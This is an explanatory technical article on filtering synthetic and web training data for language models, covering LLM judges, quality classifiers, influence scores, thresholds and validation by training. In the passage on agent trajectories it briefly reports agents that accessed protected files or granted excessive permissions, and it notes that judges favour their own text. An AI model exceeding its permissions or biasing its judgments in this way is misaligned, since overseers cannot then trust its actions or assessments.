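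In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. Differences too small to change a score can still decide a comparison. *FineInstructions* compared its own model with four others trained on versions of the same 300-billion-token corpus. When a judge scored answers out of ten, the *FineInstructions* model got 3.9 and the others got 3.4 to 3.6. On another benchmark, where a judge compared answers head to head, the *FineInstructions* model won 64% to 76% of the time. The benchmarks used different questions and judges, so this is only a rough illustration.

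A comparison always has a winner, even if one answer is generic and the other just echoes the question. It therefore suits a choice among candidates for one prompt, as in the preference data of Banerjee and colleagues, better than a decision about whether any candidate is good enough. Comparing all of the firm's 10,000 answers with each other would take about 50 million calls. A developer can instead compare a sample of pairs and fit a score *s* to each answer with the Bradley–Terry model:

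$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

If *a* beats *b* in three quarters of comparisons, their scores differ by about 1.1. The scores still need a zero point, which could be set using a few answers that an expert considers barely acceptable.

A rubric lists what the judge should look for. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a rubric-based filter selected for educational value. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the rubric for other languages. The judge adds one point if a page has some basic information on educational topics, even if the page also contains advertisements. It adds a third point if the page introduces key concepts from school curricula and a fifth if the page is outstanding for teaching.

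This rubric is laid out like a checklist, but its items describe levels of quality. The second point, for example, goes to pages that may be superficial, disorganised or incoherent, which hardly describes an excellent page. The judge therefore has to pick one level, so the result is close to an ordinary single score. In a real checklist, each criterion can pass or fail independently. For the pump answers, the criteria could be cause, action and support in the manual.

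### What the judge receives

A judge can check an answer only against its prompt and what it learned in training. If the prompt contains just the question and the answer, a cutout temperature of 95 °C looks as good as the correct 85 °C.

*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* gave its reviewer only the source statute to check answers against. This makes the task easier, because comparing two texts requires no knowledge of German law. But the reviewer can't detect when another statute overrides the source, so it may accept an answer that is faithful to the source but wrong in practice. It also rejects correct answers that rely on a neighbouring section missing from the prompt.

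*FineInstructions* handles faithfulness mostly before the judge runs, by requiring that at least 80% of each answer be excerpts from the source document. The judge then rates how well the answer fits the question. In practice, the judge also removed some answers that had no basis in the document.

The two projects differ more in their evidence that the judge helps. *FineInstructions* trained models with and without the judging stage and found that the stage improved results overall, especially on AlpacaEval. This is the right experiment, but AlpacaEval uses another language model to pick the winner in head-to-head comparisons, so part of the gain may come from the two judges favoring the same kinds of answers.

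The German-law project didn't test the effect of filtering separately. Google's Gemma 3 model correctly answered 36.8% of open questions on the German Civil Code before training, 46.6% after training on simple pairs from a single prompt, and 76.4% after training on the reviewed pairs. But the reviewed pairs also came from a more elaborate generator with four levels of difficulty. The project left the reviewer out of the simple version to keep that baseline minimal, so we can't tell how much of the 30-point gap is due to filtering.

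### From scores to a decision

Adding up rubric points lets an answer's strengths compensate for its faults. Suppose the firm's rubric gives one point each for relevance, stating a cause, recommending an action, brevity and support in the manual, and the filter keeps answers with at least four points. An answer that invents a temperature but meets the other four criteria passes, although support in the manual matters most for safety.

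The German-law reviewer discarded any pair that failed even one of its three criteria. This rule catches the invented temperature, but it also rejects more good answers with each added criterion. If each criterion wrongly fails 5% of good answers, independently of the others, three criteria discard 14% of them and ten discard 40%. A reasonable compromise is to require support in the source and add up the scores on the other criteria.

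Whole-number scores also produce many ties, which makes it hard to keep exactly the best 30%, for example. A developer with access to the judge's token probabilities can get a finer score by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to "4" and 0.4 to "3", the score is 3.6.

### Classifiers that copy a judge

Language-model judges are affordable for 10,000 answers but rarely for web-scale data. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that trains models on primary-school material, estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. Developers therefore use a judge to rate a sample, then train a much smaller model, called a quality classifier, to predict the ratings.

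For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. A linear regression then learned to predict the rating as a weighted sum of the values in each page's embedding. Running this classifier on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of H100 GPU time. The filter kept pages with a predicted score of at least 3, about 1.3 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

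On held-out pages, the classifier reached an F1 of 82%. F1 combines the share of pages the classifier kept that Llama had rated 3 or higher with the share of all pages rated 3 or higher that the classifier kept. Because Llama's ratings served as the correct answers, F1 measures how well the classifier matches those ratings, and Llama's own errors don't lower it. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), human raters scored pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama judge did, on pages chosen because rewriting had shifted their classifier scores the most.

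A classifier may also imitate a model that was itself chosen for its agreement with another model. For *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained four classifiers of 149 million parameters each to reproduce Llama 3.3 70B's ratings of professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. They had chosen Llama from seven candidates because its ratings agreed best with GPT-4's on 1,000 texts. The classifiers' F1 scores of 87% to 92% measure agreement with Llama, and none of these steps measured usefulness.

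Training models on the filtered data gives better evidence. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu beat those trained on FineWeb and other open web datasets, with the largest gains on benchmarks of school and university knowledge. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the final result of one trained on Matrix, another dataset, with almost ten times fewer tokens. The judge was prompted to look for text suited to teaching, so gains on exam questions are expected, and they are weaker evidence of the data's value for other uses, such as casual conversation.

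### Classifiers trained on a trusted set

Developers can also train a quality classifier without using a language-model judge. They collect a small trusted set, such as encyclopedia articles or good answers to questions, and train the classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web text. The classifier then estimates the probability that a text came from the trusted set, and that probability is the text's quality score. Developers used such filters for GPT-3, the first LLaMA and PaLM.

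It seems natural that the highest scores go to the texts most like the trusted set, but this is false. Let *p*_T(*x*) be the probability of text *x* in the trusted set and *p*_O(*x*) its probability in ordinary text. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both, Bayes' theorem gives the best possible score:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x) + p_O(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_O(x)}$$

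The score rises whenever *r* rises, so ranking texts by score is the same as ranking them by the ratio *r*. Training on unequal numbers of trusted and ordinary texts would multiply *r* by a constant and leave the order unchanged. A text can have a high ratio because it is common in the trusted set or because it is very rare in ordinary text.

Suppose the firm's trusted set is answers by its own technicians, and the ordinary set is web pages about machines. The shares in this example are invented.

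| Kind of text | Share of trusted set | Share of ordinary set | Ratio *r* | Score *s* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations of a fault | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.80 |
| Lists of fault codes | 15% | 0.2% | 75 | 0.99 |
| Advertising | 5% | 79.8% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The technicians mostly write explanations, but lists of fault codes score highest because they are so rare on the web. If the firm keeps the top 20.2% of web pages, it gets both explanations and lists, without the advertising. If it keeps only the top 0.2%, it gets nothing but lists, so the stricter filter yields a dataset that is less like the trusted set.

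### Higher benchmark scores, worse fit to the trusted set

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested whether this happens with real data. They took RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, as the ordinary set and built a filter from each of several trusted sets. These included OpenOrca (instructions with model-written answers), KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich web documents), a mix of OpenHermes and Reddit explanations, openwebmath (mathematical web pages), and the questions from ARC-Easy (a school science benchmark). For each filter, they kept the top fraction *k* of the web text, varying *k*, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the result. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating documents during training.

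Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as *k* shrank. With openwebmath, however, very strict filtering reduced accuracy, probably because the selected text became too specialised.

They also measured each model's loss on the trusted set itself. Loss is the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the next token, so lower is better. For a model that learned its training data perfectly, it would equal

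$$H(T) + KL(T \,\|\, K)$$

where *H(T)* is a constant that depends only on the trusted set *T*, and the second term measures how far the kept data *K* is from it. If stricter filtering brought the data closer to the trusted set, the loss would keep falling. For every trusted set except ARC-Easy, it fell at first and then rose, in a U shape. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

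To find the cause, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, loss kept falling on the highest-scoring group but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. Averaging the ten curves gives the U shape. The filter thus selects web text that resembles only those parts of the trusted set, such as the fault-code lists in the example, that are unlike ordinary web text.

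That part also seems more useful for benchmarks. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens from either the full KnowledgePile set or its top tenth. Only the top tenth improved accuracy on ARC-Easy. They also tried CRISP, a method that samples web text to match the trusted set as closely as possible. It achieved a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but also lower benchmark accuracy. CRISP gave good benchmark results only when the trusted set was the benchmark itself.

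The paper claims that filtered web text can beat the trusted set as training data even when the trusted set is large enough to train on. Nait Saada and colleagues had no large hand-made set to test this, so they used the top 20% of the web text, as ranked by the OpenOrca filter, as a new trusted set. They trained a second classifier on it and used that classifier to select the top 1% of the web text. A model trained on this 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. Both datasets are filtered web text, so the result mainly confirms that a stricter filter can beat a looser one. A comparison with a large set of carefully written text would be more informative.

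This all assumes that the classifier estimates the ratio well, but real classifiers rely on superficial features. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier learned to use length as a sign of quality. Removing long documents from OpenOrca did not fix this. The bias disappeared only when the ordinary examples in the training set matched the OpenOrca texts in length.

### Corrupted text as a comparison

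Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether the classifier's score behaves like a scale from clean to dirty text. They call a dataset better conditioned than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second does:

$$L(\text{trained on clean}, \text{tested on dirty}) \le L(\text{trained on dirty}, \text{tested on dirty})$$

This can give the clean data an advantage only when training is limited, because a model may learn general patterns faster from clean text. With unlimited training, the best way to predict a dataset is to learn from that dataset.

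The first experiment used a hand-made scale of data quality, in which each dataset had a different share of documents with their tokens shuffled into random order. A model trained on a less shuffled dataset usually predicted a more shuffled dataset better than a model trained on the more shuffled one did, although training on completely unshuffled text was an exception. The pattern largely held for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so small models are enough to test for it.

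The classifier's scores showed no such order. When Nait Saada and colleagues trained on text from separate score bands, the middle band was better conditioned than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, possibly because it was more diverse. They conclude that the classifier measures something closer to style or subject than to general quality.

I'd put less weight on this test than on the U shape.

A filter can fail the test and still select useful text, because a developer doesn't need a model that predicts spam or advertising well. But if it fails, its score is not a universal measure of cleanliness, so text that scores 0.9 isn't always better than text that scores 0.7.

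### The case for filtering anyway

Nait Saada and colleagues don't recommend abandoning these classifiers. They argue that the filter works by removing bad text at scale, and that a small trusted set is more useful for building a filter than for training, because it lacks the diversity of web text. In the pump example, removing the advertising is a large gain regardless of which of the other two kinds of text the classifier ranks first.

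Noise removal can't explain the whole gain, however. If it did, lenient filters should produce most of the gain, but accuracy usually kept rising as the filters became very strict. Part of the gain probably comes from selecting text that resembles the benchmarks, as the paper also acknowledges. No trusted set was best on every benchmark. A developer whose target isn't exam questions can count on the benefit from removing noise, but has to test whether the rest of the gain carries over.

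A classifier trained on web pages may have had no training examples that resemble a generator's output. Both probabilities in the ratio are then close to zero, and the score depends on how the classifier extrapolates. If the firm instead used its generator's output as the ordinary set and the technicians' answers as the trusted set, the ratio would be highest for whatever the generator rarely writes, which includes typing errors and workshop slang as well as good diagnoses.

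### Learning how to combine scores

If no single score measures usefulness, a developer can measure which combination of scores does best in training. Zhuang and colleagues started with 25 scores for each text. Eleven were simple counts, such as the share of words without letters. Three compared a text's words with those of books, Wikipedia or mathematical text, and eleven came from classifiers. The combined score is a weighted sum:

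$$Q(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{25} w_j \, Q_j(x)$$

To find the weights *w*, they drew 256 random sets of weights and used each one to select training data. They trained a model with 18 million parameters on each selection and measured its validation loss. They then fit a regression model to predict the loss from the weights, which let them search many more combinations without training more models. They averaged the combinations with the lowest predicted loss and used the result to select 30 billion tokens for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

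| Selection method | Average benchmark accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 43.78 |
| Random, with 60 billion tokens | 45.70 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 45.76 |
| Best single score (another classifier for educational value) | 46.16 |
| All 25 scores, equal weights | 44.65 |
| All 25 scores, learned weights | 47.01 |

Learned weights also beat random selection for larger models, by 1.7 points at 3.3 billion parameters and 3.1 points at 7.2 billion. Keeping only texts that did well on every score was less effective, and with many scores it left too little text to train on.

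The weights are hard to interpret. Writing style received almost none (0.05%), but selecting by writing style alone gave 45.83, two points above random selection. A low weight therefore means that a score adds little to the others, though it may still be useful by itself. Of the 25 weights, 22 lie between 3.7% and 5.6%, close to the 4% of equal weighting. The learned weighting differs mainly in nearly dropping three scores, yet it gains 2.4 points over equal weighting. Either those three scores make selection considerably worse, or part of the gap is due to chance.

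Searching for the weights took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but rating the whole collection of 627 billion tokens took about 1.4 times as much computation as training that model. Rating, searching and training together took more computation than training on 60 billion random tokens would have, so the method saves computation only when the ratings are used to train several models or a larger one. For the 3.3-billion-parameter model, rating took 17% as much computation as training.

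The method weights qualities by validation loss instead of a developer's opinion about which ones matter, so it assumes that low loss on the validation set reflects what users need. If it doesn't, the search will find the wrong weights. The method also assumes that tiny models rank the weights as large ones would. Zhuang and colleagues checked this only over a small range, where proxy models of 46 million parameters led to a selection that overlapped 94.6% with the original.

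### Estimating each text's influence

Influence scores estimate how much one text would improve a particular model. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OptimSyn*, apply them to synthetic question-answer pairs. The method relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step on text *z* moves the parameters θ by −ηΓ(*z*), where η is the step size and Γ(*z*) is the direction that the training algorithm computes from the gradient. For a small step, the loss ℓ on a validation question *z′* changes by approximately

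$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx -\eta \, \nabla \ell(z') \cdot \Gamma(z)$$

The loss falls if the two lists of numbers point in similar directions. Fan and colleagues replace the product with a cosine, which ignores the lengths of the lists, and add up the results over several saved versions θ₁, …, θ_T of the model:

$$\text{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z'; \theta_i), \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

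To get a model from which to take the gradients, they first train the target model on 10% of the synthetic data.

This score could distinguish between two correct answers about the pump that a judge would rate equally, because it depends on what the model has already learned. Fan and colleagues also found that datasets with gradients close to those of the validation set tended to give better results, but datasets with close embeddings did not reliably do so, which is a problem for any filter that uses only embeddings.

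To test the score, they drew random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 pairs, trained a model on each and compared the model's accuracy with the subset's influence. Influence explained 57% of the variation in accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones. Few metrics for synthetic data have such direct evidence, though nearly half the variation remains unexplained.

The results on medical benchmarks are less convincing. The validation set for medicine was the test split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that was also one of the benchmarks, so the MedQA result is not an independent test. Even there, the method only tied with the best competing dataset, at 58.75%. It came first on one of the other five medical benchmarks.

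One baseline in *Meta-rater*, MATES, trains a small classifier to predict influence and selects the web text with the highest predictions. It scored 43.79, against 43.78 for random selection. This suggests that the benefit of selecting by influence can disappear when a small classifier predicts it, though it doesn't refute Fan and colleagues, who computed influence directly and for a narrower task.

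Computing influence directly takes a lot of compute. Fan and colleagues report about ten hours for 20,000 samples on eight H200 GPUs. That figure seems to include generating the pairs and training the model that writes the generator's rubrics, with influence as the reward, so scoring alone should take less time. At that rate, the firm's 10,000 pairs would take five hours on the same hardware, and the roughly one billion pairs in *FineInstructions* would take more than 4 million GPU-hours.

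Like learned weights, the influence score depends on the validation set, which now has to represent the questions technicians will really ask. The score applies only to one model at one stage of training, so a developer who changes the model has to compute it again. It is also computed for each text separately, so 100 near-copies of the strainer answer would all get nearly the same high score.

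## Setting the threshold and checking the filter

A score ranks texts, but the developer still has to decide what score is high enough. The thresholds in *FineInstructions* and FineWeb-Edu may not suit equipment manuals. To find its own threshold, the firm needs some pairs whose quality it knows independently of the filter.

### Labelling a sample by hand

The firm draws 200 of its 10,000 pairs at random before filtering. Two technicians mark each pair good or bad with the manual open, without seeing the judge's scores, and discuss any disagreements. If they labelled only pairs that had passed the filter, they would find false accepts but no false rejects. The firm could use such a sample to audit a finished dataset, but not to set a threshold.

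The judge then scores the same 200 pairs from 1 to 5. The counts below are invented.

| Judge's score | Good pairs | Bad pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 70 | 2 |
| 4 | 56 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 140 | 60 |

With the threshold at 4, the filter keeps 126 of the 140 good pairs (90%) and 12 of the 60 bad ones (20%).

The sample has only 60 bad pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad pairs kept is wide, from 12% to 32%. The interval for good pairs is 84% to 94%. To estimate the share of bad pairs kept to within 5 points, the technicians would need about 250 bad pairs, which means labelling more than 800 pairs in all. With a better generator they would have to label even more, because fewer of its pairs would be bad.

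### Choosing the threshold by cost

Let *A* be the cost of a false accept and *R* the cost of a false reject. If the firm keeps every pair with a given score, it pays *A* for each bad one. If it discards them all, it pays *R* for each good one. Keeping them is cheaper when

$$A \times \text{bad} < R \times \text{good}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad P(\text{good} \mid \text{score}) > \frac{A}{A + R}$$

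The pairs that scored 4 include 56 good and 10 bad ones, so they are worth keeping if a false accept is less than 5.6 times as harmful as a false reject. The pairs that scored 3 include 10 good and 18 bad ones, so they are worth keeping only if a false accept is less than 0.56 times as harmful. A threshold of 4 is therefore right for any ratio between 0.56 and 5.6, and the firm doesn't need a precise estimate of either harm.

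The calculation has to use the pairs at each score, because the average over all the kept pairs is misleading. Lowering the threshold to 3 would add 28 pairs, 18 of them bad, yet 82% of all the kept pairs would still be good.

A false reject matters little when the generator can write a replacement for a cent or two. It matters more when the pair concerns a rare fault that the generator seldom explains correctly, or when the filter is applied to web text, which can't be produced on demand. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another filtered web collection, achieved their benchmark gains by removing 90% of the data, which makes them less suitable for long training runs such as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens.

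The harm from a false accept also varies. A vague answer wastes a little training, but a wrong cutout temperature can ruin a motor. For answers that give temperatures or pressures, the firm might set the ratio at 10 and keep only pairs that score 5. Applying that threshold to everything would discard half of the good pairs. Nait Saada and colleagues found with web text that stricter selection can also move the data away from the texts a developer wants to imitate.

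### The same filter with a new generator

The share of good pairs among those the filter keeps depends on the generator as well as the filter. If π is the share of good pairs before filtering, *t* the share of good pairs that the filter keeps and *f* the share of bad pairs that it keeps, then

$$\text{share of kept pairs that are good} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose the firm switches to a cheaper generator and only 30% of its pairs are good, while *t* and *f* stay at 90% and 20%.

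| | First generator | New generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good pairs written | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Bad pairs written | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Good pairs kept | 6,300 | 2,700 |
| Bad pairs kept | 600 | 1,400 |
| Share of kept pairs that are good | 91% | 66% |

The filter makes errors at the same rates as before, but a third of the training set is now bad. To bring the share of good pairs back to 91%, it could keep only 3.7% of the bad pairs. The best threshold may also change. With the new generator, the pairs that score 4 would include about 1,200 good and 1,170 bad, so they are worth keeping only if a false accept does no more harm than a false reject. Raising the threshold to 5 would increase the share of good pairs to 87% but leave only 1,500 good pairs.

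There is a warning sign that costs nothing. The filter kept 69% of the first generator's pairs and keeps only 41% of the new one's. If *t* and *f* are still the same, the firm can even work out the new share of good pairs:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share kept} - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.41 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.30$$

But a new generator often has new faults, and then *f* changes. Suppose many of its bad answers fluently restate the question, and the judge accepts 60% of the bad pairs instead of 20%. The filter now keeps 2,700 good and 4,200 bad pairs, or 69% of the total, the same share as before. The formula therefore estimates that 70% of the generated pairs are good when the true share is 30%, and only 39% of the kept pairs are good. The firm can detect this only by labelling a new sample, so it should label one whenever it changes the generator's model, its prompts or the kind of document it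 works from.

### What agreement between judges shows

Labelling takes expert time, and some projects check their judge against a second judge instead. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) did this for a dataset of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a model carrying out a task with tools. In each task, a main model delegates parts of the work to other models and decides which files and tools each one may use. The judge, GLM-5.2, passed 2,871 of 4,413 trajectories (65%). A second judge, GPT-6 Sol, assessed 100 trajectories drawn at random before filtering, using the same information and criteria, and agreed with GLM-5.2 on 91 of them.

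The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 84% to 95%, so the other judge would probably decide differently on 200 to 700 trajectories across the whole dataset.

Some agreement is due to chance. Two judges that each passed a random 65% of trajectories would agree 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.91 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} = 0.80$$

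A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so the two judges clearly respond to something in the trajectories. (The calculation assumes that GPT-6 Sol also passes about 65%.)

Whether they respond to the right thing is another matter. When two judges differ on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. Their average error rate is therefore

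$$\text{average error} = \frac{d}{2} + w$$

where *d* is the share of cases on which they differ and *w* the share on which both are wrong. With *d* at 9%, the average error is at least 4.5%. If the judges made their mistakes independently, *w* would be about 0.2% and each would be right about 95% of the time. But agreement alone gives no way to measure *w*. Suppose the firm's two judges never receive the manual page, and 15% of the answers contain a plausible invented temperature. Both judges accept all of these. They can still agree on 91% of the pairs, although their average error is now at least 19.5%.

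Judges may share mistakes because they lack the same information, follow the same badly written criterion or have learned from similar text. Earlier studies cited in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) found that judges also tend to favour longer answers and their own text. Favouring their own text is a concern for the trajectories because GLM-5.2 both generated and judged them. GPT-6 Sol didn't generate them, so its high agreement with GLM-5.2 is some evidence that GLM-5.2 was not simply approving its own work. The agreement is no evidence against a preference for length, which both models may have.

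*From Procedures to Permissions* presents the comparison as a measure of how much the choice of judge matters, and it is good evidence for that. The paper also takes the result as support for filtering with a language model, which is harder to justify without human labels. Detection of rare faults is another gap in the evidence. GLM-5.2 identified 129 trajectories, about 3%, that had accessed protected files. A sample of 100 would contain about three of those, too few to show whether the judges detect them reliably.

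A small number of expert labels would help a great deal. An expert could decide the nine disputed cases and check 50 on which the judges agreed. If the judges were right on all 50, shared errors would probably affect no more than about 6% of the agreed cases.

### Testing the filter by training

Even perfect agreement with the technicians would not show that the pairs are useful for training. To test that, the firm needs at least three training sets:

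- the 6,900 pairs that the filter kept
- 6,900 pairs drawn at random from the original 10,000
- all 10,000 pairs, with training stopped after the same number of steps

The first two sets are equal in size, so a difference in their results comes from the selection. Comparing the filtered set with all 10,000 pairs shows whether the discarded pairs were worth keeping. The student (the model trained on the data), the training settings and the test questions must be the same each time. Technicians should write the test questions.

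The firm also has to repeat each run with several seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the texts. Niklaus and colleagues, who rewrote web pages for Hugging Face, trained 72 models to measure the effect of these choices and found that their benchmark average varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points. If those figures are standard deviations, two single runs could differ by up to about 1.4 points by chance. Averaging five runs per set reduces this to about 0.6 points.

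Their gains from adding synthetic text, 4.71 to 5.23 points, are far above that. Smaller gaps need more care because Hugging Face reports a single seed for each configuration. For example, rewriting pages as lists of frequently asked questions scored 14.45 and an older question-and-answer format scored 14.58, a difference too small to rank them.

### When filtering helped and when it hurt

The training test in *From Procedures to Permissions* is more persuasive than the agreement figure. One version of the student learned from verified trajectories and another from a random selection. The student scored 30.8 before training, 44.6 with verified data and 32.8 with random data on a benchmark that combines task completion with the precision of the permissions granted. If the random selection resembled the full set, about a third of its trajectories had failed the judge's criteria, and including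 them reduced the student's gain from nearly 14 points to 2. The paper gives one figure per version, so the variation between seeds is unknown, but the gap is large.

Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt generated tasks in a command-line terminal, then trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on records of the attempts. One filter removed incomplete attempts, and a stricter one kept only those that passed the task's automatic tests. They tested the trained models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 human-verified tasks.

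| Filter | Trajectories | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 264,207 | 12.4 ± 2.29 |
| Completed attempts only | 104,603 | 6.74 ± 2.20 |
| Successful attempts only | 83,448 | 5.06 ± 2.11 |

Pi and colleagues offer two explanations: the filters discarded more than half of the data, and failed attempts teach the student to recognise errors and recover from them. The experiment can't separate the two because the filtered and unfiltered sets differ in size. Training a student on a random sample of 83,448 trajectories would have separated them. If that student had also scored about 5, the problem with the filter would have been that it left too little data.

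Another of their results makes me doubt that size is the full explanation. About half of the tasks came from lists of terminal skills, and the rest were adaptations of existing problems. Training on the 139,841 skill-based trajectories alone also gave 12.4, so dropping the weaker, adapted ones, nearly half of the data, did no measurable harm. Perhaps the filters removed many useful trajectories, such as those on hard tasks, which DeepSeek would have failed more often. The tests may also have rejected correct work, because a language model wrote them and Pi and colleagues did not generate reference solutions to check them against.

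The effect was weaker on existing mathematics, coding and software-repair problems converted to the terminal format. Removing incomplete attempts cut that set by only 13%, and the score fell from 9.66 to 8.09, which is within the margins of error. On the mathematics problems alone, the filtered set did slightly better.

The two projects also differ in what a student learns from a failed trajectory. A student that copies excessive permissions learns the habit its benchmark penalises, but one that copies a failed attempt to compile a program may still learn how to read the error message. Before discarding failures, a developer should therefore consider whether the steps that led to them are worth imitating.

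### Whether quality scores predict student gains

Developers would rarely need training tests if scores predicted their results. An early systematic attempt to find out was AgoraBench, a benchmark that compares generators by training students on their output. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, had six models each write 10,000 examples in nine settings, which combined three subjects (mathematics, code and following instructions) with three ways of generating data. They trained the same student, Llama-3.1-8B, on each set without filtering and measured the performance gap recovered:

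$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{score of reference model} - \text{score before}} \times 100$$

The reference was Meta's own instruction-trained version of the same model, which reportedly learned from over 10 million human-curated examples. If the student's score rose from 40 to 55 and the reference scored 70, the PGR would be 50%. A negative PGR means training made the student worse.

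How well a model solved problems did not predict how useful its generated data was. When models wrote new coding problems with solutions, examples from the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered 55.7% of the gap, while those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much better at coding, recovered 23.4%.

Kim and colleagues then measured the data itself. Two judges and a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scored the answers. They also measured the difficulty of the instructions, the diversity of the texts and how improbable each answer was under the student model. No single metric stood out. They combined the metrics and the generator's problem-solving ability into five summary variables, which explained only 32.5% of the variation in student gains, though this was more than problem-solving ability explained alone.

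The relevant figure for predicting student gains is 32.5%, which may be optimistic because a regression with five variables fits some noise. The paper also gives a much higher figure, 93.4%, and describes it as the share of variation in student gains that the five variables explain. But that figure comes from principal component analysis, which measures how much of the variation in the metrics themselves remains after they are reduced to a few variables.

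Later results are more favorable to quality scores when the texts come from a single dataset. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) sorted generated texts by an audit score for faithfulness and divided them into four groups of 1,373. It trained a small model on each group to detect which aspects of education a text discusses. Detection F1 rose from 0.285 for the lowest-scoring group to 0.335, 0.383 and 0.411 for the highest. Group size can't explain the rise because the groups are equal, although the test texts were also synthetic. Training on all four groups together gave 0.418, slightly more than the best group alone, so discarding the other three would have shortened training but not improved F1.

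Scores for source documents also help predict benchmark results. Niklaus and colleagues trained models separately on original web pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had rated 4 or 5 and on pages it had rated 0 or 1. Models trained on the highly rated pages averaged 11.82 on their benchmarks, and those trained on the low-rated pages averaged 8.83. They then had a model rewrite both groups as tutorials and mixed each set of rewrites in equal parts with highly rated original pages. Models trained on these mixtures averaged 14.30 and 12.99, so the gap shrank from 3 points to 1.3. They conclude that source quality matters less when the other half of the mixture is good. But that half was identical in both mixtures, which by itself could reduce a gap of 3 points to about 1.5. In a similar comparison, *BeyondWeb* reports 49.2% for rewritten high-quality pages and 48.6% for rewritten low-quality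 ones, again with the same original pages added to both.

Replacing half of the highly rated text with rewritten low-rated pages raised the average from 11.82 to 12.99. Filtering out those pages before rewriting them would have lost that gain.

Scores predict training results much less well when developers compare generated datasets of different kinds. *It's All Training* (2026) used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to rate 100 documents from each of six English collections, and a synthetic collection called SYNTH came first. A second classifier had ranked the collections in the same order. Yet when Niklaus and colleagues trained models on four synthetic collections, SYNTH produced the lowest average, 10.03, while the best reached 13.54. The two projects compared different sets of collections, and SYNTH's developers designed it for a different training method, so the conflict is less direct than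 it looks. Even so, neither classifier's ranking predicted SYNTH's low average.

The blog post *synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators*, which summarizes the Hugging Face experiments, reports that scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier could mislead and that scores from DCLM's classifier were moderately predictive. Some of the formats that trained the best models received lower scores after rewriting. This may be partly because a classifier that learned from educational prose marks down tables, which were among the best formats in the training tests, for not looking like prose.

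A quality score also can't account for what the student has already been trained on. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* rated 1,000 human-written documents at 3.28 out of 5 on average, but their estimated influence on the student was close to zero (0.01) because the student had already been trained repeatedly on most of the content.

This evidence supports using a judge to filter one generator's output, but gives much less support for using the same judge's average score to choose between generators.

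Editing texts to raise their scores requires separate evidence that the edits make the texts more useful. According to *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, earlier work validated scores only by selecting high-scoring texts and showing that they trained a better model. In the paper's own pipeline, which turns speech into question-answer pairs, cleaning and refining the text improved its quality scores but not its usefulness for retrieval, where a model looks up relevant texts and answers from them. The firm could run a retrieval test without training anything, by letting a model consult the pairs while it answers technicians' questions. However, retrieval tests only the content, and a student model also learns style and format from its training data, so a good result would not replace the training test.

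## Testing whether style alone can pass the filter

If a language model rewrites the generic pump answer as a list under a heading, the technician still learns nothing from it. A filter that rejects the original but accepts the list is responding to style. The firm can check for this without training a model by changing one property of a text and comparing the filter's scores for the two versions.

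### Paired tests

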